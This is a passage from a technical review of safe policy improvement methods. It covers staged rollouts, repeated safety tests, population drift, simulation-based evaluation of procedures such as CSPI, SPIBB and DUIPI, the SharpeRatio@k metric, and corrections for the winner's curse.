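| Method | Fallback, varied history | Extra reward | Fallback, baseline-only history | Extra reward |
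|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 0.8% | 94.1% | 0.1% |
| Direct bound on the difference | 19.4% | 5.6% | 91.8% | 0.1% |
| Direct bound, recalculated | 0.5% | 6.1% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| No constraint | 0% | 6.1% | 0% | 2.7% |

With a varied history, the best method achieved almost all of the possible improvement. With records only from the baseline, the usual situation for a service considering its first change, the constraint prevented about a third of the possible improvement. The unconstrained algorithm broke the limit in 16.4% of those runs, and the other methods never did. These results come from simulations in which rewards followed the linear model that the algorithm assumed.

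### Releasing a change in steps

Software companies usually limit the harm from a new version by giving it to a few users first. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a fixed seven-day schedule for automatic updates, which reach 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users. Developers can pause the release for up to 30 days in total, but the percentages don't depend on how the update performs.

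Giving a new version to only a small share of users limits the loss per day but also yields little information. If a share q of users gets the new version, the variance of the estimated gain is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), so the standard error at 5% is 2.3 times as large as at 50%. In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) found that experiments at LinkedIn took four steps on average, with about six days at each. They recommend moving to 50% as soon as the risk appears small, then staying there for at least a week.

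They give the example of a change that lowers revenue by 1%. Testing it for two weeks at 10% exposure loses as much revenue as 1.4 days at full exposure and fails to detect the drop, while testing it for two days at 50% loses only as much as 1 day at full exposure and does detect it. This argument depends on LinkedIn's users returning often, so that a longer trial adds little new information. If the users were new each day, as at a counselling service, the two weeks at 10% would give the more precise estimate.

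Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, let the results determine each step. The user sets a loss budget and a probability δ of exceeding it. The loss is the total difference between how users fared with the new version and how they would have fared with the old one. At every stage, the algorithm combines a prior with the results so far, then finds the largest group, up to half of all users, for which the predicted chance of exceeding the budget is within that stage's allowance δₜ. The allowances must satisfy

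1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δ_T) ≤ δ.

With δ = 5% and ten equal stages, each allowance is 0.51%.

The following schedule applies their formula to one of their simulated settings, with 500 users per stage and a loss budget of 500 units. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 3.2 units. The calculation assumes that average outcomes at each stage equal the true averages.

| Stage | Users given the new version if it gains 1 unit per user | If it makes no difference | If it loses 1 unit per user |
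|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 250 | 206 | 139 |
| 3 | 250 | 250 | 139 |
| 4 | 250 | 250 | 35 |
| 5 | 250 | 250 | 9 |
| 6 | 250 | 250 | 3 |

The first group is small because the prior is wide. It gives each version's average a standard deviation of 10 units, so at the 0.51% level the new version could lose 36 units per user, and 14 users could use up the budget. If past releases justified a standard deviation of 1, the first group could have 132 users.

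The harmful version reaches 338 users by the sixth stage and loses about 338 units. The algorithm then almost stops, although 162 units remain, because no one can know exactly how those users would have fared with the old version.

In 5,000 simulated releases for each of four kinds of outcome, the loss exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, well below the 5% limit. The limit did not hold when the new version's effect worsened with each stage, because the algorithm kept predicting losses from earlier, better results. Li and colleagues also found that a release whose effect starts out negative and later improves can proceed faster if the company saves part of its budget for later stages.

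### Ten updates in a row

A service that keeps improving its policy will run the safety test many times. If every candidate is slightly worse than the policy in use and the tests are independent, a 5% limit per update allows a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of at least one harmful adoption in ten updates. With candidates like those in the N(0,1) example, where a 5% test led to a harmful adoption in 0.75% of cases, the chance is about 7%. The real risk would probably rise over time, because each successful update makes the policy in use harder to beat.

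Each adopted policy has to become the next baseline. Suppose the original policy returns 25% of clients to work and its first replacement returns 28%. A second replacement that returns 26% would pass a test against the original policy, but adopting it would lower re-employment by 2 percentage points. The test should compare the two replacements on new data. The estimate that led to the first replacement's adoption is likely to be too high, so using it as a fixed threshold would make the next test too strict.

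Thomas and colleagues describe Daedalus, an incremental version of their 2015 algorithm. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the safety test and collects new data with the one that has the highest predicted value. A new policy joins the list only if it passes the test and is predicted to outperform every policy already there. In the experiments, the test's floor stayed at the estimated value of the initial policy, but the user may raise it after each update. With a fixed floor, only the predictions guard against a later policy being worse than an earlier replacement.

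Daedalus discards its test data whenever it adds a policy. Because those data influenced which policy ran next, they also influenced later candidates and can no longer test them independently. A second version keeps all the data but lacks the strict guarantee. In three test problems, its error rate was at most 0.6%, below the 5% limit.

Frequent updates also improved the results. After 200 trajectories in the mountain-car problem, updating along the way gave an average score of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single update. This was because better policies supplied more useful data about further improvements. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) observe in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that data from one policy give precise estimates only for similar policies, so a service that always runs a single policy tends to approve only small changes. They recommend running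 several different safe policies at once.

The guarantee for Daedalus applies to each update separately, so over k updates the chance of at least one policy below the floor can be as high as kδ. Thomas and colleagues give this limit as 2δ, which is correct only for two updates. To keep the overall limit at 5%, a service has to divide that 5% among all the updates in its programme, and it can do this with the formula that Li and colleagues use for stages.

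With ten planned updates, each test has a level of 0.51% and a cutoff of 2.57 standard errors instead of 1.645. A candidate whose true gain is two standard errors would then pass 28% of the time, down from 64%. If the number of updates has no fixed end, the levels can shrink with the square of the update number. For an overall limit of 5%, they are 3.1% for the first update, 0.77% for the second, 0.34% for the third and 0.03% for the tenth. The tenth test needs about 3.6 times as much data to give a candidate the same chance of passing as an ordinary 5% test.

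### When the population changes

Repeated updates take time, and old data may no longer describe the current population. Avery and colleagues distinguish a sudden change, such as moving a trial to a hospital with older patients, from gradual drift. After a sudden change, their method pauses, observes the new patients' characteristics and reweights the old records to match. For gradual drift, it gives older records less weight and uses standard care in every other trial to keep the records current.

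In simulations, correct reweighting kept violations below the limit, but ignoring a sudden change invalidated the predicted bounds. Reweighting corrects only for changes in who the patients are, and users must be able to detect those changes.

Giving old data less weight also limits how precise an estimate can become. If a service collects equal amounts of data each month and halves the weight of its records every month, all its records give no more precision than three months of equally weighted data. If one month of data gives a standard error of 1 point, the combined standard error never falls below 0.58 points. A candidate must have an estimated gain of at least 0.95 points to pass a 5% test, however long the service waits.

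A fixed floor is especially unreliable when conditions change. A recession that lowers re-employment by 3 points under every programme would make good candidates fail, and a boom would let harmful ones pass. Comparing people who receive the old and new policies at the same time removes this error and also shows whether the new policy's advantage is shrinking.

To continue the comparison after adoption, a service has to keep some people on the old policy. Xu and colleagues describe holding back about 5% of users for more than a month to learn whether an effect lasts. If the new policy gains 2 points, a 5% holdout lowers the average gain by 0.1 points during the holdout. The estimate is also less precise than with an even split, so a holdout of this size suits services with many clients.

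## Judging a procedure by its error rate, adoption rate and realised gain

Running a selection procedure once on a service shows which policy the procedure chose, but not whether that policy is better than the baseline. In a simulation, the analyst sets the true gains and can run the whole procedure hundreds of times, from the choice of candidates to the final test, to measure how often it does harm and how much it gains.

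### Two kinds of simulated population

The analyst first builds a population in which every candidate is slightly worse than the baseline, and records the share of runs that end in a harmful adoption, which should be at most δ. The analyst then builds populations in which some candidates are better, and records how often the procedure adopts a better policy. The average true gain over all runs, counting zero when the procedure keeps the baseline, estimates the procedure's expected improvement.

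The losses in the first population have to be small. A candidate two standard errors below the baseline passes a 20% test only 0.2% of the time, so a procedure meant to test at 5% but actually testing at 20% would look safe. If the data come from an experiment that gave everyone the same chance of treatment, the analyst can instead shuffle the treatment labels. Every candidate then has a true gain of zero, and the share of runs that adopt anything should be at most δ.

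With 500 runs and a true error rate of 5%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so an observed rate of 6.5% is weak evidence that the procedure exceeds its limit. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,600 runs.

Simulated data should have the same features that make the real data difficult to analyse. The Best-of-N rule described earlier exceeded its 5% limit because few records were usable at large N. A simulation with evenly spread weights would not have revealed the problem.

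### The average gain among adopted policies

It is tempting to judge a procedure by how good its adopted policies are, but this rewards procedures that hardly ever adopt anything. In the earlier example, where true gains and noise both follow N(0,1), the two averages move in opposite directions:

| Rule | Adopted | Average gain among adopted policies | Average gain over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
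| Adopt if the estimate is positive | 50% | 0.56 | 0.282 |
| 20% safety test | 27.6% | 0.86 | 0.236 |
| 5% safety test | 12.2% | 1.17 | 0.143 |
| 0.1% safety test | 1.4% | 1.80 | 0.026 |

The 0.1% test adopts only candidates with outstanding results, so the few that pass are very good. But it achieves less than 10% of the gain that the most lenient rule achieves.

The adoption rate can mislead in the other direction. Candidate C in the earlier example was more likely to pass than B, but had only about half of B's expected improvement because its gain was smaller.

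### Tests of CSPI and CSPI-MT

Cho and colleagues checked their two procedures in three synthetic populations and on the French counselling data. CSPI tests one cutoff and CSPI-MT can test several. In the synthetic populations, each person's score was equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, and half of the people received the treatment at random.

| Population | Average effect of treatment | Baseline |
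|---|---|---|
| First | Equal to the score | Treat no one |
| Second | 4 for scores of at least 1.5, −2 for scores of −1.5 or less, and 0 in between | Treat everyone |
| Third | −0.25 at every score | Treat no one |
| French job seekers | Unknown | Private counselling for everyone |

The experiment on the French data used samples of 25,000 records, drawn with replacement from 33,797 participants, with age as the score. It included 500 simulations at each of 10 or 20 tolerances between 1% and 20%. The comparison methods were two versions of the 2015 procedure of Thomas and colleagues, adapted to measure gains over the baseline, one using a t-test and the other a Hoeffding bound.

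The third population, with 2,000 observations, was the check for harm described at the start. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate was wrong in more than 80% of runs, while the safety tests' error rates stayed within their limits. The check could have been harder. Given the variances in this design, treating everyone is about 0.45 standard errors worse than the baseline in the test set, so a correctly calibrated 5% test would pass that policy only 1.8% of the time.

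In the populations with real gains, the Hoeffding version never adopted anything, although at least half of the cutoffs improved on the baseline. Its error rate and expected improvement were therefore both zero. At δ = 5%, CSPI-MT, like CSPI, had a much higher pass rate than the t-test version. At the strictest tolerance, 1%, CSPI and CSPI-MT both had at least four times the t-test version's expected improvement. That ratio is a poor guide to how much a service would gain, because the t-test version may gain almost nothing at that tolerance.

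Testing several cutoffs helped most in the second population. There, the only improvement on treating everyone is to stop treating the eighth of people with the lowest scores, which gains 0.25. Every cutoff from −1.5 to 1.5 achieves this gain, but the higher ones also stop treatment for people it does not affect, which makes their estimates noisier. With a small selection set, a procedure can easily pick one of these noisier cutoffs, and if it tests only that one, it will often keep the baseline.

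The synthetic comparisons favoured the new procedures because Cho and colleagues gave them an outcome model of the correct form. The French data required a more flexible model, and the advantage was smaller. The French results also depend on treating the original participants as the whole population. If the gain from public counselling in the original experiment was partly luck, the simulation still treats all of it as real. Resampling can show how often each procedure would find gains of the estimated size, but not whether those gains exist.

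### Abstention with small and large samples

*Policy Learning with Abstention* studies a method that leaves uncertain cases to the baseline, and reports the method's average gain, rate of harmful adoptions and rate of improvements. In its simulations, each person had five characteristics between 0 and 1. The average effect of treatment for people with given values of the first two, X₁ and X₂, was 2(X₁ + X₂ − 1), so treatment helped about half of the population. The simulations varied the noise, the quality of the baseline and the sample size (200 to 5,000).

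The abstention method built five candidates with abstention bonuses from 0 to 0.20 and adopted the first that passed a safety test. It was compared with both versions of the 2015 procedure and with empirical welfare maximisation, which also had to pass a safety test in this comparison. Over more than 2,000 repetitions at δ = 5%, the abstention method's error rate stayed at or below the limit.

With 500 observations or fewer, empirical welfare maximisation did better. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method found improvements more often and had larger gains. The abstention method probably did worse on small samples because it tested five candidates, so each had to pass at the 1% level. A candidate with a true gain of two standard errors therefore had a 37% chance of passing, compared with 64% for a single candidate tested at 5%. The method also splits its training data in half, which hurts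 most when there is little data.

The main text of *Policy Learning with Abstention* describes the gain as the average among accepted policies, but the appendix defines it as the value of the chosen policy minus the baseline's, which would be zero whenever the method kept the baseline. Only the appendix's definition measures expected improvement. The number of runs per setting is also unclear, since the main text gives 100 and the appendix 500. With 100 runs, an estimate of a true 5% error rate would have a standard error of 2.2 points, which is imprecise for any one setting.

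In separate simulations without a safety test, abstaining policies beat empirical welfare maximisation in most settings. But the score included the abstention bonus of 0.05, so these results are weak evidence of a real gain.

### Guarantees for sequences of decisions

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that build policies for sequences of decisions. Some, such as SPIBB, limit how far the new policy may depart from the baseline. Others lower the estimated value of actions with few observations and then optimise without that limit.

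Scholl and colleagues used two benchmarks. One generated random decision processes with 50 states. The other, Wet Chicken, simulates a boat on a river. The boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times and recorded its average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%.

Scholl and colleagues found that methods that lowered the estimated value of uncertain actions had the best average performance, especially with large data sets. When data were scarce, methods that limited departures from the baseline did better in the worst 1% of runs. A service that looked only at averages would therefore choose a different method from one concerned about bad outcomes. These results are optimistic because the researchers tuned every method on the same benchmarks they used to test it.

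They also found a gap in the theory behind Nadjahi and colleagues' soft variant of SPIBB. Its guarantee for repeated rounds assumes that the average error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the error at the current one, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose one state leads with equal probability to n final states. Each final state then has about 1/n as many observations, so its error is about √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the ratio must be below about 1.05, but with just two final states it is already about 1.41.

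Scholl and colleagues repaired the algorithm by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions look at least as good on average as the baseline's. The repaired version has a proof but performed slightly worse than the original. Another variant, which can lower the probability of uncertain actions more freely, performed best in the SPIBB family but has no proof.

As in the grid problem, SPIBB's guarantee required an unrealistic amount of data. Scholl and colleagues calculated that limiting the loss to 8 points in Wet Chicken, where the baseline scores about 30, requires a threshold of 1,832,114 observations for each state–action pair. That figure corresponds to δ = 95%, and at the intended 5% their formula gives about 2.07 million.

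They therefore left SPIBB out of the test of guarantees and compared the repaired soft method with DUIPI, which subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each action's estimated value. Both had settings at which their lower bounds should hold in at least 99% of runs. The baseline scored 29.5.

| Steps of data | Soft method: worst 1% of runs | Soft method: lower bound | DUIPI: worst 1% of runs | DUIPI: lower bound |
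|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The bounds held in every run, which suggests that they were too cautious. The soft method's bound stayed 8 points below the baseline however much data it had, because the user fixes that margin in advance. DUIPI's bound rose clearly above the baseline only at 500,000 steps, or an average of 4,000 for each of the 125 state–action pairs. Its bound also relies on approximations, such as treating values as normally distributed and errors as uncorrelated, so it may not hold in other problems. The original version of DUIPI could also choose actions that never occurred in the data, so Scholl and colleagues added a rule against this.

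The 2015 procedure of Thomas and colleagues was not rerun for this comparison because earlier studies had found it uncompetitive. The comparison therefore shows how well the tested methods build candidate policies, but not how they would perform with a safety test on separate data.

### SharpeRatio@k

Many organisations use estimates from past data only to draw up a shortlist, then try the shortlisted policies on real users. An estimator that puts bad policies on the shortlist exposes users to them even if the final choice is good. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a score that takes this into account:

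SharpeRatio@k = (best true value in the top k − V(π₀)) / standard deviation of the true values in the top k.

The top k are the policies that the estimator ranks highest, and the baseline is the policy that collected the data. The name comes from the Sharpe ratio in finance, which divides an investment's return above a risk-free rate by its volatility.

Suppose two estimators each make one mistake. X underestimates a good policy by 9 points, and Y overestimates a bad one by 9 points.

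| Policy | True value | Estimate by X | Estimate by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 28 | 19 | 28 |
| C | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Baseline | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 29 |

X and Y have the same mean squared error (16.2) and the same rank correlation with the true order (0.4), and both correctly put A first. But with k = 3, X shortlists A, C and the baseline, while Y shortlists A, D and B. Trying Y's shortlist would give some users policy D, which is 5 points worse than the baseline. The best gain is 5 points for both, but the standard deviation is 2.1 for X and 4.3 for Y. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation gives scores of 2.4 for X and 1.2 for Y.

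Kiyohara and colleagues compared five estimators on seven standard control tasks, with ten trials of each task. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by mean squared error in 42 of the 70 trials. In the mountain-car problem, the estimator with the lowest mean squared error produced some of the worst shortlists of more than three policies. The best estimator there also depended on k, the size of the shortlist, so an organisation should choose an estimator only after deciding how many policies it can try.

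The score's weakness is that the standard deviation penalises unusually good policies as well as bad ones. If policy A had a true value of 40 instead of 30, X's best gain would triple, but its score would fall from 2.43 to 2.26. A shortlist with true values of 26, 26 and 26.1 would score 23, although its best policy gains only 1.1 points. In one of Kiyohara and colleagues' examples with a strong baseline, an estimator that ranked policies at random scored higher than one that consistently underestimated them. A service with a limit on harm should also report how many shortlisted policies are worse than the baseline, and by how much.

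### Correcting the reported gain

After adopting a policy, a service usually has to say how much it expects to gain. The estimate that passed the safety test is too high on average, even if the service tested only one candidate on fresh data. With a standard error of 0.5 points, a candidate passes a 5% test when its estimated gain exceeds 0.82 points. If the true gain is 1.2 points, the estimates that pass average 1.39. If the true gain is 0.2 points, the candidate passes 11% of the time, and the estimates that pass average 1.06.

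One correction takes the selection into account directly. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in *Inference on Winners*, describe it for two policies with independent, normally distributed estimates. Let x be the winner's estimate, s its standard error and b the level it had to exceed to win. The corrected gain is the value of μ that satisfies

Φ((μ − x)/s) = ½ × Φ((μ − b)/s).

With this value of μ, half of the estimates high enough to win would be above x and half below.

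Suppose a service tests two independent candidates, each with a standard error of 0.5. At δ = 5%, an estimate has to exceed 0.98 to pass, and the service adopts the higher of those that do. The winner's estimate is 1.5 and the runner-up's is 1.2, so b is 1.2. If the winner's true gain were 1.09, its estimate would exceed 1.2 in 41.4% of samples and 1.5 in 20.7%, exactly half as many. The corrected gain is therefore 1.09. The result depends heavily on how close the runner-up came:

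| Runner-up's estimate | Winner's estimate | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or lower | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.15 |

The last figure does not mean the service should go back to the baseline. When two candidates are almost level, the winner's lead contains little information about its true gain, so the correction becomes very noisy.

Lower bounds have the same problem. With a runner-up at 1.2, the conditional 95% lower bound is −1.05, whereas the simultaneous bound from the safety test is 0.52. The conditional bound has to be correct in 95% of the samples in which this particular candidate wins, which is much stricter than the simultaneous bounds' requirement of 95% of all samples. A service that has promised to limit harm across all uses of its procedure needs only the simultaneous bounds.

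In a later version of the article, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It combines the conditional correction with simultaneous bounds, which limit the width of its intervals. They applied the methods to American neighbourhoods chosen for their estimated effect on the adult incomes of children from poorer families. The gains below are averages over 50 urban areas, in percentiles of the income distribution, relative to the neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers lived.

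| Method | Estimated gain | Width of confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The correction can also show that selection was not the main problem. JOBSTART, an American training programme for people who had left school early, ran at 13 sites in the 1980s. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years. When the government tried San Jose's approach at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the JOBSTART results, the uncorrected estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But San Jose's estimate was so far above those of the other JOBSTART sites that the corrections hardly changed it. Andrews and colleagues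 conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the failure elsewhere.

A service with a record of past candidates could report the posterior mean instead. If past gains followed N(0,1), an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5 would shrink to 1.2, whatever the runner-up's estimate. This removes the bias on average only if the prior is right. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, where a normal prior was an imperfect fit, the resulting intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

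The formula above assumes independent estimates, so it does not apply to neighbouring age cutoffs. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a method that allows any dependence between candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) develops conditional intervals for several winners at once, which would suit a shortlist.

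No correction is best in every case. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that uncorrected estimates of the winner's value had the least bias when treatments differed greatly. When treatments were similar, cross-fitting did better, and the hybrid intervals were wider than necessary. They also warn that removing bias usually adds variance, which can make a worthwhile improvement look too uncertain to adopt. A service can avoid this by basing the decision on its safety test and using the corrected estimate only to forecast the gain.
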